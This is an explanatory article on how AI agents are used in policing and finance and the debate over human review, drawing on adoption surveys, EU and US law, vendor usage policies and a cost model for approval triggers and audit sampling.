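# Autonomous AI in policing and finance, and the removal of human review

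## What human review is and where AI now acts without it

Human review of an AI decision is a check by a person who can see the grounds for its output and has the power to change it. Police forces and financial firms have used automated tools such as fraud scores, credit scores, license plate readers and facial recognition for decades. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, both have also begun to give general-purpose AI systems work that can lead to an arrest, a frozen account, a refused loan or a moved payment. The people who build, buy, regulate and study these systems disagree about whether a person must check such decisions, when, and with how much power to overturn them.

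### Basic terms

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as summarizing a case file, writing software and answering a customer's question, unlike a model built only for credit scoring. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of financial firms said they run internal workflows on general-purpose models from outside suppliers. The report uses the near-synonym "foundation model".

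An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to plan and carry out several steps toward a goal without a person telling it each step. An agent told to deal with the night's suspicious payments might query the payments database, look up customers' past logins, compare addresses, and then call the function that locks an account. An agent can take only the actions its tools allow, so one with read-only access to the same records could be just as wrong about a payment but could not lock the customer's account.

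A serious decision is one with a legal or similarly weighty effect on a person, such as an arrest, a loan refusal or an account freeze. There are three levels of human involvement in such decisions. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A fully automated decision takes effect with no person involved beforehand. The last two can be hard to tell apart in practice. An employee who can lift any account freeze but checks the list only once a day is nominally on the loop, but if a freeze makes a customer's rent payment bounce before that check, the decision was fully automated for that customer.

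Human review also requires more than a person's presence. The reviewer needs enough information to judge the machine's output and the power to act on that judgment. Someone who sees only a risk score of 0.93 lacks the information, and a call-center worker who can read the whole file but cannot unlock the account lacks the power. A reviewer with both can override the machine, meaning depart from what it recommended. Routinely approving outputs without examining them is rubber-stamping. Even a conscientious reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that a participant at the institute's roundtable of police leaders described tools whose outputs staff accepted without scrutiny, although nobody had ever chosen to give up review.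 The institute concludes that a "human in the loop" must be designed into the work by deciding who checks what and when, and that declaring it in a policy does little.

### Five steps in a decision

A decision can be split into five steps: gathering information, recommending a course, deciding, acting, and hearing an appeal. An appeal is review by a person after the decision has taken effect, usually at the request of the person affected. An organization can remove people from one step and keep them at another. One lender might use software to gather information and recommend a course, have a loan officer decide every refusal, and pay out approved loans automatically. Another might automate everything up to the refusal letter and employ people only to hear complaints. Both could truthfully tell a regulator that humans review their lending.

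Gathering may not be the safest step to hand over to AI, even though writing a summary doesn't directly affect anyone. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, by the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2025), explains that prosecutors rely on the police report when they first decide on charges, as do judges when they decide on pretrial detention. The report later informs the plea bargain and the sentence. A person makes each of these decisions, starting from the narrative in the report.

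Later steps also depend on earlier ones, because an appeal needs a record of what came before. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained usage logs from Draft One, a product of the police technology company Axon that drafts reports from body-camera audio. EFF could learn little from the logs about how officers had used it. If an officer generated a report several times, nobody could tell afterward whether the software had interpreted the audio differently each time.

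### From a payment to a warrant

An invented case shows how the steps connect across the two sectors. A roofer sells his old pickup truck to a stranger for $9,400. The stranger pays with money stolen from a hacked bank account and never re-registers the truck. The roofer's bank runs an agent that looks for such payments. The police investigating the theft run a system that searches bank reports, plate-reader records and camera footage together.

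| What happens | Step | Where a person could check |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's agent pulls the payment, the roofer's account history and his logins | Gather | An analyst looks for what is missing, such as the reason for the payment |
| The agent rates the money as likely proceeds of fraud and proposes a freeze | Recommend | An analyst reads the reasons and considers innocent explanations |
| The agent settles on the freeze | Decide | An analyst approves or refuses it |
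| The account locks | Act | A supervisor watching the queue lifts the lock |
| The agent reports the roofer to the authorities | Act | A compliance officer reads the report before it leaves the bank |
| The police system finds the report, matches the truck's plate to a camera near a second victim's house, and returns the roofer's name | Gather, recommend | A detective goes back to the footage and asks who was driving |
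| An officer seeks a warrant | Decide | The officer tests the evidence before swearing to it; a judge can refuse |
| Police arrest the roofer | Act | The arresting officers hear his account and can call the detective |
| The roofer disputes the freeze and the warrant | Appeal | A bank employee with power to unlock the account; a court |

The agent was right about the payment but wrong about the man. If the bank has automated its side and the police have not, an officer and a judge must still act before the roofer can be jailed, and the warrant would satisfy any rule that requires a human decision. Yet both are reading a file in which a bank report and a plate match seem to corroborate each other, when a single truck sale explains both. The bank treated filing the report as an action, but the police received the report as evidence, and it need not state that no person had read it.

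Calling the roofer before the freeze might have cleared up the suspicion. But the same call would warn a real money launderer and give him time to empty the account, which is a significant part of the case for letting the machine freeze accounts first.

Vendors already sell financial firms software that monitors transactions and sorts alerts with no person involved. Autonomous AI in policing is partly a forecast. Police already use facial recognition to identify possible suspects, but in Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, Ferguson describes a coming "agentic policing" in which officers put all their data into a model, ask for the most likely suspect and then work backward from the answer.

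### How far finance has gone

The broadest adoption figure for finance comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge. Between October 2025 and January 2026, it surveyed 203 fintechs (technology-first financial companies) and 149 traditional institutions. Of these 352 firms, 52% reported using "agentic AI", the industry's term for AI agents. This includes 29% that were running pilots and 23% that had moved beyond pilots to live use. Counting pilots, 57% of fintechs and 45% of traditional institutions reported using it.

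Firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves, and the Centre warns that those keener on AI may have been more likely to respond. The 52% may also overstate adoption of agents, since only 30% of firms counted agentic AI among the kinds of AI they had already achieved. The Centre cites a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia which found that 21% of financial institutions had deployed agents. That figure is close to the Centre's own 23% for use beyond the pilot stage, and is probably a better guide to adoption than the 52%.

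The Centre's glossary also defines agentic AI broadly, as autonomous, multi-step systems that can execute complex workflows without continuous human intervention. That would cover an agent that reconciles invoices as well as one that freezes accounts. In *An agentic bank?*, written for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise taking banks' adoption claims with "a pinch of salt" because there is no clear definition behind them. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk and underwriting, and 52% for checks on money laundering and customers' identities. These figures include older single-purpose models and don't show what share of freezes or refusals happen without a person involved.

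Vendors' answers distinguish more clearly between AI that assists and AI that acts. The Centre asked 143 companies that sell AI to financial firms about the most autonomous product they offer. For 21%, that product recommends and a person decides; for 29%, it acts once a person approves; for 26%, it acts while a person can intervene; and for 24%, it runs with no person involved. Among the 60 vendors that build specifically for finance, 28% offer a fully autonomous product.

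These figures describe the products available, and buyers may use less autonomy than those products allow. Banks and supervisors who attended workshops for Project Noor, a Bank for International Settlements project on explaining AI models, reported notably little appetite for generative or agentic AI in high-stakes uses. Official statistics cannot show how much of the available autonomy firms use, because only 24% of the financial authorities in the Cambridge survey collect data on AI adoption.

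### How far policing has gone

Figures for American policing range from 23% to 83%, largely because they count different things. The 83% figure comes from the National Policing Institute, which gathered leaders from 13 mostly West Coast agencies in April 2026 at an invitation-only meeting that Microsoft hosted and helped fund. The institute reports that 83% of the agencies had formally deployed at least one AI tool and that 44% had provided no AI training. Neither percentage is possible with 13 agencies, but both are possible with 18 respondents, so the institute may have counted attendees rather than agencies.

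The National Policing Institute (2026) found lower use in a larger and less select group, 217 law enforcement attendees at a conference on police accreditation. Of these, 38% said their agencies were using AI, 32% said they were testing or evaluating it, and 20% said they were not using it. The institute considers this the reality for most agencies. *AI in Public Safety* (2026), published by PowerDMS, a company that sells software to such agencies, reports that 22.8% of 1,975 individual staff had used AI to support operations, but its sample includes firefighters, ambulance crews and prison staff. Leaders at the San Francisco roundtable acknowledged that officers use AI without anybody's approval, and none of these surveys would reliably count those officers.

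Most of the products gather information and make recommendations. Mark43, whose software serves more than 300 public safety agencies, sells one tool that drafts reports from dispatch records and body-camera footage and another that summarizes cases. The company told Stateline that dozens of agencies are "using, testing out or evaluating" them, a count that combines live use with trials. Axon's newer tools analyze live camera feeds and answer questions from an agency's own data, according to the trade report *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026).

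Some police departments already use AI daily. In New Jersey, officers in several towns rely on it to draft incident reports, and Trenton tracks pedestrians and drivers with AI-powered cameras (News From The States, *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations*, 2026). Elsewhere, Honolulu announced a pilot of Axon's report-drafting software last year, and Britain's new national center, PoliceAI, is piloting AI in up to ten forces to sort and summarize digital evidence.

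Vendors and some police agencies stress that officers review, verify and approve whatever the software produces, but how much checking this involves varies. Axon's *AI Era Plan Q1 2026 Update* (2026) promotes a feature that suggests labels for evidence, which officers can "review and confirm in seconds". A few seconds may be enough to check a label, but an officer who approved an arrest narrative that quickly would not have properly reviewed it.

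In policing, AI comes closest to acting without prior approval in dispatch. The *AI in Law Enforcement Research Brief* (2025) from PORAC, a California police officers' association, cites Arlington, Virginia, where AI built into the dispatch system filters 35% of non-emergency calls away from more urgent ones. If no dispatcher confirms the sorting, the software decides who waits. None of the products described here decides on an arrest. Police mostly use AI for the steps before a decision, while financial firms can buy systems that also make the decision and act on it.

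### Why the question is contested

Firms want less human review because people are slow and cost money. In the Cambridge survey, 53% of the firms that answered named speed and the capacity to handle more work as a benefit of AI. When a payment clears in seconds, an analyst has no time to read a file.

Police forces are short of staff. Around 75% of officers in a survey cited in Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) said understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies. Some vendors claim that AI cuts the time spent on reports by 80% to 90%, but the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* questions whether the savings are real. Any time an officer spends checking an AI-drafted report also reduces the savings.

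Mistakes in policing and finance are unusually hard on the people they affect. Police can use force and take away a person's liberty, and a bank can cut a household off from its wages and rent money before anyone in it knows why. A faulty model can harm more customers than a careless analyst because it can repeat its error on every account it handles, not just the files one person reviews.

People who weigh these pressures take four positions. Some hold that a person must make every serious decision before it takes effect, even where that takes more time and money. Others would have people supervise the system as a whole and let an agent act alone until it meets an approval trigger, a preset condition, such as a payment above a limit, that requires it to stop and ask. Supporters of automation with a right of appeal would let decisions take effect at once, provided that anyone affected can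 quickly reach a person able to reverse them. Skeptics of review argue that people miss so many of the machine's mistakes that their approval is a weak safeguard, and that protection must come from elsewhere.

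## The case for a human decision in every serious case

People who want a human to make every serious decision think an institution owes the person it acts against more than a correct result. They can hold this view without believing that humans make fewer mistakes than machines.

### Reasons and a hearing

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process generally requires a government to tell people why it plans to take away their liberty or property, and to hear their side. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron examined automated government systems that often did neither. Welfare computers in California and Texas cut off benefits without warning. The notices that did arrive explained little, and the systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record (an "audit trail") of the facts and rules behind each step. A family can't show that the computer applied the wrong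 rule without knowing which rule it applied.

Citron argues that a hearing may not repair the damage because hearing officers are prone to automation bias. The usual impartiality rules don't cover this bias, since courts disqualify officers for personal ties to a party, not for trusting software. An expert witness could examine the program for errors, but under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a court weighs the benefit of any extra safeguard against its cost to the government. If, to use invented figures, an expert costs $40,000 and a family stands to lose $3,000, the family will not get the expert. Citron responds that this comparison leaves out most of the benefit. If the expert finds a faulty line of code that has cut off 5,000 such families, correcting it helps all of them at almost no further cost, so the court should compare the $40,000 with $15 million.

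Citron still accepts automation where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human prejudice is a bigger danger than automation bias. Software can apply a rule such as a speed limit, but Citron would leave standards to people, such as whether someone drove reasonably for the conditions, along with any policy that lets someone plead extenuating circumstances. Probable cause for an arrest is also a standard. A lender's policy of refusing anyone with three missed payments is a rule, so her test would permit some automatic refusals that stricter supporters of human decisions reject.

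Citron was also writing about software that fixes the outcome for each set of facts in advance. A general-purpose model can read a letter about a hospital stay and take it into account, so the claim that machines can't handle the unforeseen is much weaker than it was in 2008. The demand for reasons and a hearing still stands, because it never depended on what software could do. Citron and Ryan Calo later argued in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies should adopt tools only when doing so strengthens the foundations of the agencies' legitimacy.

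Constitutional due process binds governments, not private companies like the roofer's bank. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) proposed applying its basic safeguards to scoring systems anyway. Regulators would test the systems for fairness and accuracy, and people would get a meaningful chance to challenge a decision based on a wrong score.

### Suspicion of one person

An officer in the United States needs probable cause to make an arrest, meaning facts that point to a particular person and a particular offense. Ferguson is concerned that software has begun to write the reports that prosecutors and judges rely on for those facts.

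Axon launched Draft One in April 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo model. The officer selects a body-camera video, software transcribes the audio, and the language model turns the transcript into a narrative with blanks for details that the officer must supply. The officer then edits the text and signs off on it. According to Mary Fan, who reviewed Ferguson's article for the law journal Jotwell, the program also inserts a nonsense detail as a check, which the officer has to find and remove. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that this check helps much, because the planted errors don't resemble the ones AI is likely to make.

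Draft One works from sound alone, so its drafts omit gestures that nobody mentions aloud and may include background noise. When a Utah officer uploaded a recording with a movie playing in the background, the AI reportedly wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. Anyone would catch that error, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found a more troubling one in an assault case while testing three kinds of generative AI. They told the system that the victim was not taken to a medical facility, without saying why, and the system wrote that the victim had refused to go.

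When a language model drafts a police report, it fills gaps with what is usual in similar reports, but probable cause depends on what happened in the particular case. Ferguson calls this danger "generative suspicion". If an officer searched a man's pockets and only afterward noticed the smell of marijuana, a draft that blurs the order of events could make an unlawful search look lawful, and the prosecutor would have no reason to doubt the report.

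Ferguson also thinks the tedium of paperwork gives people some protection against minor arrests. An officer who must spend an hour writing up a minor arrest has a reason to give a warning instead, and software that writes the report in minutes removes that reason. Fan raises the objection that officers were pasting stock phrases into near-identical reports long before AI. Ferguson concedes that much report-writing is already filling in forms, but argues that authorship still matters because the officer who wrote the account has to vouch for it. That seems right for a contested search, though authorship seems much less important in a report of a stolen bicycle.

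### A judge who could be judged

These arguments would weaken if machines came to give better reasons and write more accurate reports than people. But in 2019 the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued from principle that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbor of theft could one day stand trial under the same law, before jurors much like herself, while an AI judge could not. They call this property role-reversibility, and their argument for it would hold even if machines outperformed people by every practical measure. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that exchanging places makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in theory.

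Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is valuable for the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. Role-reversibility could then be necessary only while humans do the judging. The strength of this reply depends on the end. A legislature could require a machine to be lenient if the aim is restraint in sentencing, but if the aim is that citizens should answer only to their equals, it is hard to see what a machine could offer instead.

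The principle fits a criminal court best and extends fairly easily to the officer who decides on an arrest. But a bank analyst who approves an account freeze is not governing anybody, so supporters of human decisions in finance have to rely mainly on the argument that people are owed reasons and a hearing.

### Europe's rules on automated decisions

European law comes closest to making this position a binding rule, and it covers private firms. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has covered decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

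The GDPR prohibits such fully automated decisions unless one of three exceptions applies: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, and the GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring as a possible use of such a law. In the excepted cases, the GDPR therefore accepts an appeal in place of a human decision. Britain, which inherited the GDPR, has since relaxed its version further.

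Police work on criminal cases falls under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Consent is not an exception here, which makes sense because a suspect is in no position to refuse. A national or EU law can still authorize such a decision if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, religion or health.

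Both articles cover only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so it seems a company could avoid them by letting software produce a score and having an employee press the final button. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA gave only general information, arguing that the bank had made the decision.

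The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bank, which made the formal decision, could not explain the score, and the agency, which could, would have owed the applicant nothing. They left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

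The ruling moves the legal test to an earlier one of the five steps of a decision, from deciding to recommending. A vendor whose AI rates customers for a bank may therefore be legally making the decision, even though it never meets the customers and a bank employee signs each refusal. But the court set no threshold for how strongly a lender must draw on a score. It was also interpreting the GDPR, so the ruling doesn't directly answer the same question about a police force that nearly always acts on a system's suggestions.

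### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able to halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (European Commission, *Article 14*). For most systems, the article does not require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop could satisfy it.

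The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, softens this requirement. One of the two may be the person operating the system, and an automatic record of both verifications in the system's logs can be enough. A log showing that two people each clicked "confirm" is weaker evidence than a note of what each of them compared.

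The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police may therefore be exempt, even though a wrong match can lead them to detain someone. Another article of the Act still forbids police to make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded footage. An officer must rely on something besides the match, but the Act does not specify how much.

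The Act also classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud. A lender's scoring model would therefore need human oversight under Article 14, but the agent that froze the roofer's account probably would not, so he would have to rely on the GDPR.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and many police systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical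 standards that companies can follow to show that they comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

### State laws on AI-drafted police reports

Utah law requires each police agency to have a policy on which generative AI tools its staff may use, and for what purposes. A police report written with AI must carry a disclaimer describing the AI's role and a certification that its author has checked it for accuracy.

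California's governor signed a more demanding law, SB 524, in October 2025. According to Ferguson's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, agencies must mark every AI-assisted report. They must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings went into it. The draft cannot serve as the officer's statement. With both versions, a defense lawyer can see whether the officer corrected the draft or left it unchanged. The Federation of American Scientists' memo lists no other state with a law on AI-written reports, and Congress has passed none.

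Disclosure matters because readers can't tell which reports the software drafted. The ACLU, the American civil liberties group, describes a study in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, read 80, of which Draft One had drafted 20. The officers did no better than a coin flip at identifying those 20. Ferguson cites an investigation that found police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately switched off the software's disclosure settings. Elsewhere, officers pasted AI text into reports they presented as their own, so their chiefs could not tell which reports AI had drafted.

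Neither law requires anyone to compare the report with the video. Utah relies on the officer's certification, and California's records are useful only if someone looks at them. Ferguson points out that more than 95% of criminal cases end in plea bargains, so there may never be an occasion to look. The ACLU wants more than disclosure, and its *AI Generated Police Reports Raise Concerns Around Transparency, Bias* opposes any police use of the technology. As a middle course, officers could write down what they remember before they see the AI's version, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests that departments settle this question in their policies.

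### The AI companies' own rules

The companies that make general-purpose models also restrict these uses in their customer terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including credit, insurance and law enforcement, without human review. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, from December 2024, forbids automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk fields, including finance, without human supervision. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review output before it becomes final in fields such as lending and insurance. This requirement applies to consumer-facing products but not to dealings between businesses. Anthropic separately bans using its models to decide on parole or sentencing.

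The differences in wording matter in practice. Anthropic's rule, where it applies, requires a human in the loop. A bank could arguably meet Google's rule by having an employee watch a dashboard of freezes and occasionally intervene. OpenAI's "human review" could mean either, depending on when the review happens.

These terms are harder to enforce than to write. A company can monitor the traffic to its models and cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but a request to rate a loan applicant looks the same whether or not a loan officer will read the answer. Often there is also another business between the developer and the user. A police department that uses Draft One, for example, has its contract with Axon and may never deal with OpenAI. When anyone can download a model, the developer may not see the traffic at all. A person who is refused a loan has no contract with the AI company, and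 so has no obvious claim if the bank breaches the company's policy. The policies therefore do little to restrain a careless bank, though they give a careful bank's lawyers a reason to insist on review.

### What makes review real

The main objection to all these rules is that they require a person without specifying what the person must do. An employee who approves 400 account freezes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, yet on paper none of the freezes was fully automated. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, people who work on AI governance told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that oversight depends on a reviewer with enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to notice when something is wrong. A firm can document the training and grant formal authority but still set a workload that leaves the reviewer too little time to use either.

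Supporters reply that regulators have already explained what counts as human involvement. The 2018 guidelines on Article 22 from the EU's data protection authorities require it to be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the machine's output without any real influence on the result, because the decision still counts as solely automated. Firms should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, when they assess a system's risks.

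Citron's remedies for hearing officers would add evidence of the reviewer's reasoning. Agencies would train officers to expect software errors and require them to explain in detail why they relied on the software's findings. A detailed audit trail would give officers something specific to question. A reviewer with 72 seconds could not write such an explanation, so the requirement would force the employer either to slow the queue or to admit that nobody is reviewing the cases. However, a general-purpose model could also draft the explanation, which Citron had no reason to consider in 2008.

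The guidelines set no minimum time for a review and no expected rate of overrides. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that courts may look at results instead, and treat the score as the decision if banks refuse nearly everyone with a poor one. That test is hard to evade with paperwork, but a high rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping the machine's recommendations or the machine is almost always right. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the approved cases afresh, without seeing what the machine recommended.

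## The case for supervising the system and approving only risky actions

Checking a sample of decisions from scratch can expose careless reviewers. Some financial firms would make such sampling a main safeguard, along with limits on what an agent can do and constant monitoring of its results. A person would approve only the actions that could do serious damage. Agents work much faster than people can read, so a firm that has people approve every action must either give up most of that speed or let them approve actions unread.

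### What firms told the Bank of England

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers to find out what was holding back their use of AI. Several participants thought the usual way of validating models would become unworkable as generative AI and agents spread. Banks have traditionally tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs before they rely on it, which is difficult or impossible with more complex models. According to the Bank's summary, the rise of agents also challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several participants wanted risk management to depend more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems.

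The view could belong to most of the firms or only a few, because the summary doesn't include speakers' names or the number who held it. The Bank had also asked about obstacles to adoption, which was more likely to prompt participants to describe the drawbacks of review than its benefits. Participants disagreed about whether their own risk departments were too cautious.

Supervising the whole system can also reveal patterns that are hard to see in individual decisions. Suppose a bank's agent freezes the accounts of recent immigrants five times as often as those of other customers with similar payments. An analyst who reviews one freeze at a time may find each of them reasonable, but would see the disparity when comparing 10,000 freezes.

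### The cost of checking everything

Suppose a bank's agents take 50,000 actions a day, such as releasing payments, closing fraud alerts and freezing accounts, and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking every action would take about 4,170 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 520 people on eight-hour shifts with no breaks. If the agents also run on weekends and each reviewer works five days a week, the bank would need about 730 reviewers. If a reviewer costs the bank $60 an hour, each check costs $5 and the total is about $91 million a year.

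A very large bank could pay that, but it would be rebuilding the department that the agents were bought to replace. Cutting each check to 30 seconds would reduce the number of reviewers on shift to 52, but 30 seconds isn't long enough to read an account history and think of an innocent explanation. Customers would also have to wait for their payments to go through.

### When a check is worth its cost

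A firm that can't check everything has to decide what to check. On purely financial grounds, a human check pays when

p × L × c > k

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong action goes through, c is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and k is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that an average check prevents. If 1% of actions are wrong, reviewers catch half of those, and a check costs $5, then a check prevents an average loss of 0.5% of L. It pays only when L is above $1,000.

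The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Situation | Error rate (p) | Errors caught (c) | Cost of a check (k) | Check pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1% | 50% | $5 | $1,000 |
| Payment to a new recipient | 5% | 50% | $5 | $200 |
| More accurate agent | 0.1% | 50% | $5 | $10,000 |
| Inattentive reviewer | 1% | 10% | $5 | $5,000 |
| Thorough 30-minute check | 1% | 90% | $30 | About $3,300 |

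A single dollar limit is therefore a crude approval trigger. A bank would do better with a low limit for unfamiliar recipients and a higher one for familiar ones such as the electric company. It also needs a limit on the running total, or a thief could split a $3,000 transfer into four unreviewed payments of $750. A slow check can be better value than a quick one for large payments; by the table's figures, the 30-minute check prevents enough extra loss to justify its extra cost once L passes $6,250.

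If 2% of the 50,000 actions met a trigger, the bank would need ten or eleven reviewers to read 1,000 cases a day, instead of 520 reviewers. That saving is the main argument for approval triggers, but the argument depends on the bank knowing p, the agent's error rate. A bank that thinks its agent errs once in 1,000 cases, when it actually errs once in 100, will set its limit ten times too high. The formula also ignores the cost of delay and of correct payments that reviewers stop by mistake, both of which would raise the threshold.

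### Why the rule suits payments better than arrests

Before a payment goes through, the bank knows the most it can lose. It can sometimes recover the money, and it can compensate a customer by replacing what was lost. Where the bank has to refund stolen payments, it bears both the losses and the cost of checking, so it has good reason to weigh one against the other carefully.

The harm from a mistaken arrest has no clear price. It might include a night in jail, a lost job, and the fear of a child who watched the arrest, and it falls mostly on people outside the police department, which would pay for human review. The error rate is also hard to measure, because a guilty plea can end a case without anyone establishing whether the arrest was sound.

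Even so, the formula would usually favor a check. If someone put the loss from a wrongful arrest at $50,000, which seems low, then at an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 50%, a check would be worth up to $250, or about four hours of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. The workload would also be manageable, since a department that makes 40 arrests a day could spend half an hour checking each with two or three full-time reviewers. So supporters of approval triggers can agree about arrests with people who want a human decision in every serious case, though for different reasons. Within policing, supervising the system is better suited to high-volume work such as labeling evidence or sorting non-emergency calls.

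Account freezes fall somewhere in between. A freeze costs the bank little, so a bank that counted only its own losses would check very few of them. Most of the harm falls on the customer, who may be unable to pay rent. The amount in the account is a poor guide to that harm, since freezing someone's last $200 may hurt more than freezing $20,000 of savings. The bank might instead decide which freezes require human approval based on whether wages go into the account, whether rent is due, or whether the customer has another account to live on.

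### What a clean sample can prove

Actions below the trigger take effect without approval, so the bank has to find out afterward how many were wrong. It might have people carefully examine 300 random cases. If they find no errors, the agent's error rate could still be near 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance that all 300 cases are correct is about 5% (0.99^300). An error-free sample of 300 therefore rules out rates much above 1% with the usual 95% confidence, but a rate just under 1% remains possible, and at 50,000 actions a day that would mean almost 500 wrong decisions daily.

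As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in a sample of n cases rules out error rates above about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, or 50 wrong decisions a day, therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no errors. At five minutes a case, reviewing them takes 250 hours, which a team of eight could finish in four days. A bank can collect this sample over several weeks, as long as the agent stays the same. If the supplier updates the underlying model halfway through, the earlier cases are evidence about a system the bank no longer uses.

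These figures hold only if the people checking the sample catch every error. If they catch half, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate near 2%, or 1,000 wrong decisions a day. Random sampling can also miss a problem confined to a small group. If 1% of the actions involve customers who recently changed their names, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, so a bank that worries about such customers has to sample them separately.

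Sampling is much better at catching a sudden breakdown. If a bad update pushed the error rate to 5%, a sample of 300 decisions from the first day would contain about 15 wrong ones. By then the agent would have made about 2,500 wrong decisions, and someone would have to find and undo them.

### The Financial Stability Board's controls

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities across countries. Its consultation draft from June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists many ways to oversee agents. One is human approval of every decision, which the FSB considers suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, the draft describes a "human in command" who decides how much autonomy to allow and sets the guardrails.

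Approval triggers are among those guardrails. The FSB suggests that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval, including any step outside its original task. An agent investigating one suspicious payment would then need approval before moving on to the accounts of the customer's relatives. The weakness is that somebody must decide in advance what counts as risky. If the bank classes sending money as risky but freezing it as a precaution, no trigger would stop the agent from freezing the roofer's account. The FSB also gives a low confidence score as a reason for a person to intervene, but that wouldn't help the roofer if the agent was confident and wrong.

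For transactions above an unspecified value, the draft suggests human approval or dual authorization, which requires two people to agree. Using the earlier figures, if each reviewer independently catches half the errors, two reviewers catch 75%. The second reviewer adds only 25 percentage points for another $5, so the second check is worth its cost for transactions above $2,000. If the second reviewer sees and trusts the first one's approval, the benefit shrinks, perhaps to almost nothing.

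A stricter control restricts agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out any payment an agent proposes. But at 50,000 actions a day, the staffing problem returns, and an employee can meet the requirement by releasing a batch of 2,000 payments with one click, without checking any of them. This control seems best suited to a small number of large transfers.

The FSB also wants firms to give each agent its own identifier and log what it does. The log might record the data and tools the agent used, its reasoning for each decision, its final result and how it interpreted success. The log could show that an agent is reading more customer records than its task requires, which may be an early sign of misuse. It could also help staff override the agent or help a customer appeal.

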